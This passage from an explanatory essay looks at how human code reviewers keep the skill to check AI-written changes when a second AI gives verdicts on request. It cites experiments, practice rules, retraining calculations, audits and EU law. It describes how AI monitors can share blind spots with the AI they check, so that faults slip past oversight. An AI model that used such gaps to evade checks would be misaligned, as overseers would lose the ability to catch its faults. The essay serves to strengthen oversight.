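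In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request another person's opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than similar people who had no second opinion, and didn't reject more of its correct ones. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues think second opinions do harm mainly by disagreeing with an AI that is right, and hoped people would avoid some of this harm by asking only when they had doubts. But people who ask may be more careful than the similar people they are compared with. Among everyone who had the option, including those who never used it, the results looked much like those for people who always saw a second opinion.

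These experiments tested ordinary people on small tasks. Most research on AI advice does the same, according to *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), which instead studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose an airport to divert to in an emergency. One version of the software recommended airports. Another made no recommendation but, throughout the flight, pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. With the second version, pilots thought more about things that the software didn't cover. They decided faster when they had both the hints and a recommendation. What the help contains may therefore matter to professionals at least as much as whether they have to ask for it.

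If a company would otherwise attach the second AI's verdict to every change, a button that shows the verdict on request could be an improvement. It would at least let the engineer look at the code before she reads the verdict. The chess result doesn't contradict this, because without the button the chess players had to find the move themselves.

### Reviewers who rarely ask

Some people hardly use a help button at all. In the second puzzle experiment, 33 of the 82 people who could request help never did. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people choose suitable exercises for others with various kinds of AI support. When the AI's advice was available only on request, people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were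 unlikely to ask for it. A help button doesn't necessarily tempt people who want to avoid effort, because clicking, reading and weighing up advice takes effort, and it's often easier to go with a first guess.

Professionals may also not ask for help because they don't know they have missed something, whereas a student who is stuck on an exercise knows it. A doctor who hasn't noticed that a patient needs a cholesterol drug won't ask the software about it, and the engineer won't ask about a repeated charge that looks fine to her. People are therefore least likely to get on-demand help when they have overlooked something, which is when a second check is most useful.

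Medicine has long experience with this problem, because hospitals and surgeries use software that advises doctors about their patients. *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment* (2008) cites indirect evidence that such software influences doctors more when it alerts them than when they have to start it themselves. But doctors who get too many alerts start to ignore them. According to Physician's Weekly, prompts that demand a response can cause this alert fatigue, while prompts that doctors have to open are less tiring but easier to overlook.

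Automatic alerts may not help either. I.M. Matters (2024) reports a trial in which some doctors got an alert with specific advice when they saw a patient at very high risk of heart disease who might need stronger cholesterol treatment. These doctors strengthened treatment slightly more often than doctors who got no alert, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Premise 3 is false for reviewers who seldom ask the AI for help, since they keep nearly all their practice. But the company is then paying for a second check it rarely gets. The average number of requests per reviewer could hide both overuse and underuse, if half the team asks about everything and the other half about nothing.

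### Help that can be wrong

In the puzzle experiments the help was always correct, and the chess students could safely play whatever move the button gave them. The second AI's verdicts on code can be wrong. This might protect the engineer's skill, because she has a reason to keep checking a tool she can't fully trust. But if she overuses the button, she could let faults through as well as get less practice. The meal experiment shows how easily wrong advice can mislead people who would have done better alone.

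The second AI's errors are most dangerous when they match those of the AI that wrote the code. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI agent writes 1,000 changes and 20 of them contain a serious fault. In the company's tests, the second AI caught 90% of the faults that engineers had planted. If it does equally well on the agent's faults, it passes two of the 20. But if it learned from much the same code as the agent, it may treat the same mistakes as normal code and catch only half, passing ten.

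The two cases look almost the same to the engineer. If the second AI raises no false alarms, it approves 982 changes in the first case and 990 in the second. Of the approved changes, one in 491 is faulty in the first case and one in 99 in the second. She would have to examine hundreds of them closely to tell which case she was in. The company would get a better estimate by testing the second AI on real mistakes the agent has made.

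Lu and colleagues' result is hard to apply to the engineer's button because two AIs may make the same errors. In the experiment, asking for a second opinion helped people only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, but those opinions came from people. If a second AI agrees with the first because both miss the same flaw, asking for its opinion would make the engineer more confident in a faulty change.

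Shared errors also limit what the engineer can learn from the button. A good tutor can eventually show a student every kind of problem in the exam, but the second AI can only show the engineer faults that it recognises. Her job is justified by the faults it doesn't recognise, and she could read its comments for years without seeing an example of one.

The form of the second AI's answer makes some difference. A critique says what is wrong and where, for instance that a payment request carries no identifier. The reviewer can check that against the code in a minute, so the critique can save her work even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable. If the AI finds nothing wrong, she has nothing specific to check and must either trust it or review the whole change herself.

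Critiques have their own drawback, because reviewers tend to look where the comments are. In the experiment with planted faults, developers stayed close to the places the AI-written review mentioned. A correct critique of a minor fault could therefore draw the engineer's attention away from a serious one.

### Learning from the verdicts

Students practise in order to learn, while professional reviewers are there to reach the right decision. Students also usually find out whether their answers were right, but reviewers often never do. An engineer who approves a sound change, for example, hears nothing more about it, and if the change is faulty, the fault may surface months later and go to another team to fix.

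This difference could make AI help more useful to reviewers than to students. If the engineer writes down her own verdict before she presses the button, the second AI's answer may be the only quick feedback she gets on it. Feedback from an AI that is sometimes wrong could teach her bad habits, but she can check a specific objection herself.

People don't seem to learn much from AI advice unless they do something of this kind. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that recommendations with explanations don't lead to the incidental learning that people get from asking a colleague. They also trained software to choose, for each decision, the kind of support that would teach people most. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, it produced more learning than software trained for accuracy only among people low in need for cognition in the first experiment. The software trained for accuracy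 consistently improved people's decisions.

Experts can learn from AI when they study it deliberately, as professional board game players do. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play. The grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these ideas before and after studying them, and all four improved. One grandmaster's score rose from 0% to 42%, but another's rose only from 38% to 44%.

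These percentages are based on few puzzles. Each player saw 36 or 48 in total, and if the researchers divided them evenly over the three phases, the largest gain was five puzzles and the smallest was one. The study also had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Still, the results are some evidence that people at the top of their field can learn from an AI.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared the quality of professional Go players' moves with an AI's. Its comparison group was players who couldn't train with AI programs because they were in military service when the programs became available. The results supported the conclusion that explainable AI matters for human learning. However, players in the military may have had less time for Go in general, which could account for part of the difference between the groups.

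Chess and Go players have a strong reason to learn, because tournament rules require them to play without help. Even so, Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating, most commonly with a chess program. Reviewers who can use the second AI throughout their careers have much less incentive to study its verdicts, unless their employer provides one.

### The case for letting the skill go

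A company that wants correct verdicts may reasonably ask why its reviewers should be able to reach them without AI. People have handed many skills over to machines and been better off. Shen and Tamkin mention accountants, who left raw calculations to software and moved on to tax strategy, and they expect writing low-level code to matter less in the same way. An engineer who no longer searches for double charges might spend that time considering whether the payment system suits its customers.

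AI also lets people do work they couldn't do before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mainly building and directing AI agents. A company that requires unaided practice gives up some of this work.

A rough calculation puts the case in its strongest form. Keeping the engineer's skill is worth

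m × s × h

each year, where m is the number of serious faults that the second AI misses in the changes she reviews, s is the extra share of them that she catches because of her skill, and h is what a fault costs if it reaches customers. Suppose that she would catch four in five with the skill and one in five without it, so that s is 0.6, and that each fault costs $5,000. If the second AI misses ten faults a year, her skill is worth $30,000. If keeping it takes practice time worth $20,000, the company should pay. But if a better AI misses only two, her skill is worth $6,000, and the company should let it go.

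The answer changes again if the harm is large. If each fault costs $100,000, her skill is worth $120,000 a year even if the second AI misses only two. The case for letting skill fade is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and weakest in areas such as payments, medicine and security.

Its most serious weakness is that it also depends on knowing m. Somebody has to find the faults that the second AI misses before anyone can count them. Customers will report a double charge, but nobody reports a security hole until someone exploits it. If all the reviewers lose the skill, the number of known misses may fall only because nobody can recognise them, and the company would take this as proof that it no longer needs the skill. Choudhuri similarly writes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

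The value of m doesn't stay fixed either. If the company switches to a new agent, that agent may make a kind of mistake that the second AI has never caught. A reviewer who once knew how to find such mistakes might recover the skill in a few weeks of practice, but a junior who never learned it would take much longer and would need someone who still had it to teach her.

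## Arranging help so that reviewers stay able to check

A company that wants its reviewers to keep their skill can leave the AI in place and change when reviewers see the AI's assessment, what the AI shows them, how much they work without it, and how the company tests reviewers and staffs the reviews. Researchers have tried some of these remedies in experiments, mostly on students. Others are long-standing rules in professions such as aviation, and some are only proposals.

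### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

A reviewer who has to reach her own verdict before she sees the AI's practises looking for faults and still gets a second check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people choose first in one of the three designs in their meal experiment, but they didn't test what people could do afterwards without AI.

Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, using a task much like code review. In 2023, 97 graduate students on an online data science course looked for the mistakes in someone else's program, with a correct program for comparison. They then wrote a hint to help the program's author fix the mistakes without giving away the solution. The researchers randomly assigned each student to write hints alone, to write them with a button that showed GPT-4's hint at any time, or to write a hint first and revise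 it after seeing GPT-4's. Most students did the exercise twice, in different weeks.

| Result | Alone | Button | Own hint first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that identified no mistake | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time, first exercise | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Median time, second exercise | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average score on a later test, out of 10 | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

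Students who wrote first produced clearly better final hints than those who worked alone, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Their advantage over students with the button could easily be chance. These scores are also for work done with AI, since the students revised their hints with GPT-4's in front of them.

The later test, a set of multiple-choice questions at the end of the course, mainly about debugging, is closer to a measure of skill. The students who had used the button did worst, but differences this large would arise by chance about 18 times in 100. Only 62 students took the test, partly because a misprint in the syllabus made it look optional, and the comparison used 55 of them. Two short exercises were a small part of a four-week course, so even a useful design might not have changed the scores much.

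The most worrying result for reviewers is that students in both AI groups had trouble finding mistakes that GPT-4 missed, even trivial ones such as rounding an answer against instructions. One student found a mistake alone and then removed it from the revised hint, possibly because it wasn't in GPT-4's feedback. A reviewer who judges first can likewise abandon her view when the AI's answer differs. Mitchell and colleagues propose having reviewers record their view beforehand, which would at least let a company see how often they dropped a correct objection.

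The main drawback is the extra time, which nearly disappeared in the second exercise. The students may have become more efficient, or they may have learned to write something quickly to get GPT-4's hint sooner. Singh and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they didn't record how long students spent on the first version. An engineer who must enter a verdict on every change could likewise type "looks fine" and wait for the AI's answer.

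### Waiting without having to judge

Delaying AI help gives people time to think but doesn't make them commit to anything. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested a delay with 334 university students in Berlin, who had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another had an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Everyone then took a test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

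The delay seemed to lower students' scores, although the researchers had expected it to help. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 standard deviations. If the delay made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about seven times in 100.

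Students with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think the delay stopped students from clearing up confusion when it arose. A simpler explanation is that those who waited had ten fewer minutes with a useful tutor.

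This is a reason to let the payments engineer ask how banks recognise repeated requests whenever she likes. It is much weaker evidence about delaying a verdict, because a verdict can replace her own search for a fault, and because the students who waited didn't have to write down an answer first. Still, the result shows that a restriction can sound sensible and do no good. Students who never had the tutor guessed it would be best to read for about 17 minutes before using one.

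### Showing where to look

The AI can also mark a place that deserves attention without explaining what is wrong, which leaves more of the work to the reviewer. The alerts in the chess experiment worked this way, but every player received them, so the effect of the alerts alone is unknown.

Singh and colleagues suggest a version for finding mistakes in code. Students would write a hint alone and then see highlights on the parts of the program that are probably wrong. This would spare them from assessing a long and possibly mistaken AI explanation as well as the code. It is only a suggestion, though they cite an experiment in which highlighting likely errors in AI-written code made programmers more productive. This doesn't show that the programmers became better at finding errors themselves.

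If the second AI highlighted the line that sends the charge again, the engineer would still have to work out that the bank might already have taken the money. But the AI would have done part of her job by finding that line among several hundred, which may be harder than seeing what is wrong with it. The highlight might also draw her attention away from lines without highlights, as the comments did in the experiment with planted faults. Showing highlights only after she has read the whole change would reduce both problems.

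Mitchell and colleagues propose asking the reviewer questions instead, such as what assumption their approval rests on. This could work well for the double charge, because approving the new code rests on the assumption that no answer from the bank means no payment. A reviewer who writes that down is likely to doubt it. On routine changes the same question would soon become a nuisance, so Mitchell and colleagues would reserve such prompts for high-stakes decisions.

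The reviewer's question can also limit how much help she gets. HelpCoach pushed students towards specific questions, and a code-review tool could do the same. It could answer "What does the bank do with a repeated request?" right away, but answer "Is this safe?" only after she had given her own view.

### Limiting the number of requests

A cap on requests would preserve practice by making people choose when to ask for help. The puzzle experiments allowed one request per puzzle but didn't compare this limit with unlimited access. They found only weak evidence that a higher price for help protects learning.

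A cap on AI help is riskier in code review than in a puzzle. If the engineer has five requests a day and the sixth change is the dangerous one, she loses the second check when she most needs it. If she instead judges each change before seeing the AI's verdict, she gets much of the same practice and keeps the second check.

Mitchell and colleagues do not include such a cap in their list of remedies. They do include letting people decide whether and when to see the AI's output, which they compare with always-on assistance. This is very close to on-demand help, so it offers little to a company that already provides help through a button.

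### Requiring recent practice

Some professions make recent practice a condition of doing the job. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires power reactor operators to actively do the work for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they can resume.

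US airline pilots have a similar rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires them to have made three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more, supervised by a check pilot. At least one takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and the check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient.

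Counting practice is easy, but it doesn't prove skill. Neither of these rules requires people to do the counted work without automation. Ordinary work may also contain few of the problems that people need to practise. Suppose the engineer has to review 20 changes a quarter without AI, and one change in 50 contains a serious fault. The chance that none of her 20 contains a serious fault is about two-thirds (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If she meets one and misses it, she may never be told.

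Regulators don't rely on counting alone. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test and rehearse specified emergencies, as Gan and Gan point out. In aviation, regulators may not even have a count. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, but a government auditor found three years later that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

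Reviewers can practice on simulated work as well as real work. Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation combined with deliberate practice taught doctors some specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An engineer could review prepared changes, some with known faults, and find out immediately what she had missed. She would see more faults in an hour than in weeks of ordinary reviewing. The risk is that she gets good at finding only the kinds of fault her colleagues think to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular work without AI, either as exercises or by moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

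### Why retraining can come too late

Gan and Gan use a short calculation to show the problem with saving the cost of practice by retraining reviewers only after the second AI fails. Suppose that a company needs a capability of 1 to catch enough faults without AI, that its reviewers lose 10% of their capability each period, and that new training first takes effect four periods after the failure.

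If reviewers have a capability of exactly 1 when the AI fails, they meet the requirement only at that moment. Their capability then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training makes any difference. To have 1 left at the last of these points, they must start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

In general, reviewers' starting capability must equal the required capability divided by q^(L − 1), where q is the share of capability that remains after each period and L is the number of periods before training takes effect. If training took eight periods instead of four, reviewers would need to start with about 2.09, more than twice the requirement.

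The 10% loss is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that nothing restores skill in the meantime. Reviewers might recover some of the lost skill by checking without the AI. The company could also borrow experts or stop making payment changes until the AI is working again. If it can do either safely, it may need no reserve of skill. But if the AI has been failing without anyone noticing, the delay is longer, because the company won't start retraining until it discovers the problem.

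The cost of keeping a reserve of skill depends on how much skill the company would have kept anyway. In Gan and Gan's simulation, costs did not rise with the two weaker checkers when reviewers had to be able to catch at least half of all errors without the AI. With the strongest checker, the same requirement raised costs by about 15%.

### Testing people and the AI separately

An unaided test on known faults is the most direct way to tell whether any of these remedies works, but it takes a lot of time. Gan and Gan calculate that adding 300 sound changes to a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound ones would reduce the margin of error in a reviewer's sensitivity from about ±0.5 to ±0.3. At 15 minutes each, the 500 changes would take her 125 hours. A company would realistically have to spread the test over a year or combine several reviewers' results.

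Gan and Gan also recommend testing the AI alone and the reviewer with the AI. In their detection model, the reviewer's and the AI's contributions add up, so a combined result below the expected total means that they notice the same things or that she defers to it too much. Repeating the AI's test on current work could reveal an unnoticed decline.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in ordinary work too, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or more training. Because she has the AI's help while she does this work, the planted errors mainly test how carefully she works day to day. Someone also has to make sure a planted double charge never reaches customers.

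They also suggest monitoring for warning signs, such as reviews getting quicker while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, an engineer whose manager tracks her review times can leave a change open after she has finished with it, so that the review appears to take longer.

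### Asking people to explain AI-written work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing whether people at leading AI companies, where AI writes most of the code, understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the people who directed it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. The auditors would call the meeting at short notice, and it might last 90 minutes. People could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

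At least one person in the team would have to be able to explain each important aspect of the work, such as its design, the main decisions and how it could fail. Nobody would have to explain an AI model's behaviour beyond what experts in general understand. If a team could not give these explanations, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

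The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If teams don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of missing every time is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If they don't understand one piece in 20, the same chance requires 90 audits. A small programme could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but would often miss one that affects only a few pieces of work.

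Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that comprehension audits have no track record yet. They cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They also looked for evidence that open-source AI projects need something like an audit. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by 64% on changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54% on others. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or more of the code may need no comment.

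An audit wouldn't directly measure how well a reviewer can check without AI help. The engineer might explain the double charge perfectly because the second AI had pointed it out to her the week before. But auditors would ask how the payment code could fail, and someone who had only repeated the AI's approval would probably struggle to answer. Audits are expensive because the auditors need as much expertise as the people they question, and Bodkin and colleagues think the method may be hard to extend beyond the leading AI companies.

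### Staffing and motivation

Mitchell and colleagues also propose changes to the job itself. Companies could enforce breaks, divide long periods of oversight into shifts, and stop rewarding reviewers for the number of changes they approve. They could also make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from an approval. If the engineer's bonus depends on launching the new payment system by Friday, she has a reason not to look too hard for faults.

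Reviewers also have to find the work worth doing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found it ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. This suggests that a company should ask reviewers to put the most effort into selected changes, because reviewers who have to examine every change with equal care may stop taking the task seriously.

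### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

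As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people should keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. An employer could name an experienced overseer and never test her again. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas, which can include ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Employers must already support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes, but staff can know how AI works and still be unable to find a fault without it. An AI that reviews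 payment code probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the engineer's company would need its own reasons to maintain her skill.

### One arrangement for the payments engineer

Suppose the engineer is on a team of eight, and each member spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 changes, five of which affect payments. These numbers and all the costs below are invented.

On the 15 other changes, she can press the button whenever she likes. On the five payment changes, she can ask factual questions from the start, but she has to record a verdict and the assumption it rests on before seeing the second AI's view. The software then shows her that view automatically, because she wouldn't think to ask about a fault she had overlooked. If she has approved the change and the second AI objects, the software first highlights the relevant lines so she can look again, then explains the objection. If she has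 objected and the second AI hasn't, she must give a reason before withdrawing her objection.

When she reviews the change that causes the double charge, she might write that it is safe as long as getting no answer means that no payment was made, and realise that this is false. If she doesn't, the second AI may still catch the fault, and she can compare its objection with her own reasoning. If they both miss the fault, she has no way to learn from the review, so the team also needs practice on faults that the second AI misses.

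Each week, everyone on the team reviews the same two prepared changes without AI and then sees the answers. Over a year, half of these changes contain a fault. Where possible, the faults are taken from real mistakes that the second AI missed.

| Part of the arrangement | Extra time per engineer each week |
|---|---|
| Recording a verdict first on five payment changes, at 4 minutes each | 20 minutes |
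| Reviewing two prepared changes without AI, at 15 minutes each | 30 minutes |
| Preparing those changes, at an hour each shared among eight people | 15 minutes |
| Total | 65 minutes |

This adds about 11% to her reviewing time. The practice also tests how well she reviews without help. In 50 weeks she reviews 50 faulty and 50 sound changes, which would measure her sensitivity only to within about ±0.7. Combining the results of all eight engineers reduces the margin to about ±0.25, or somewhat more because they all see the same changes. The company could notice a large decline in the team within a year, but it shouldn't judge one engineer on a few bad weeks.

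Because retraining takes time, the company should act before the team's skill falls to the minimum it needs. It could add practice and have two people review each payment change until the scores recover.

At $100 an hour, the arrangement costs about $5,400 per engineer each year. In the earlier example, the engineer's skill was worth $6,000 a year if the second AI missed only two faults and each fault cost $5,000. Spending $5,400 would then be hard to justify, since the arrangement might preserve only part of the skill. If each fault cost $100,000, her skill would be worth $120,000 a year, and preserving a twentieth of it would cover the cost.
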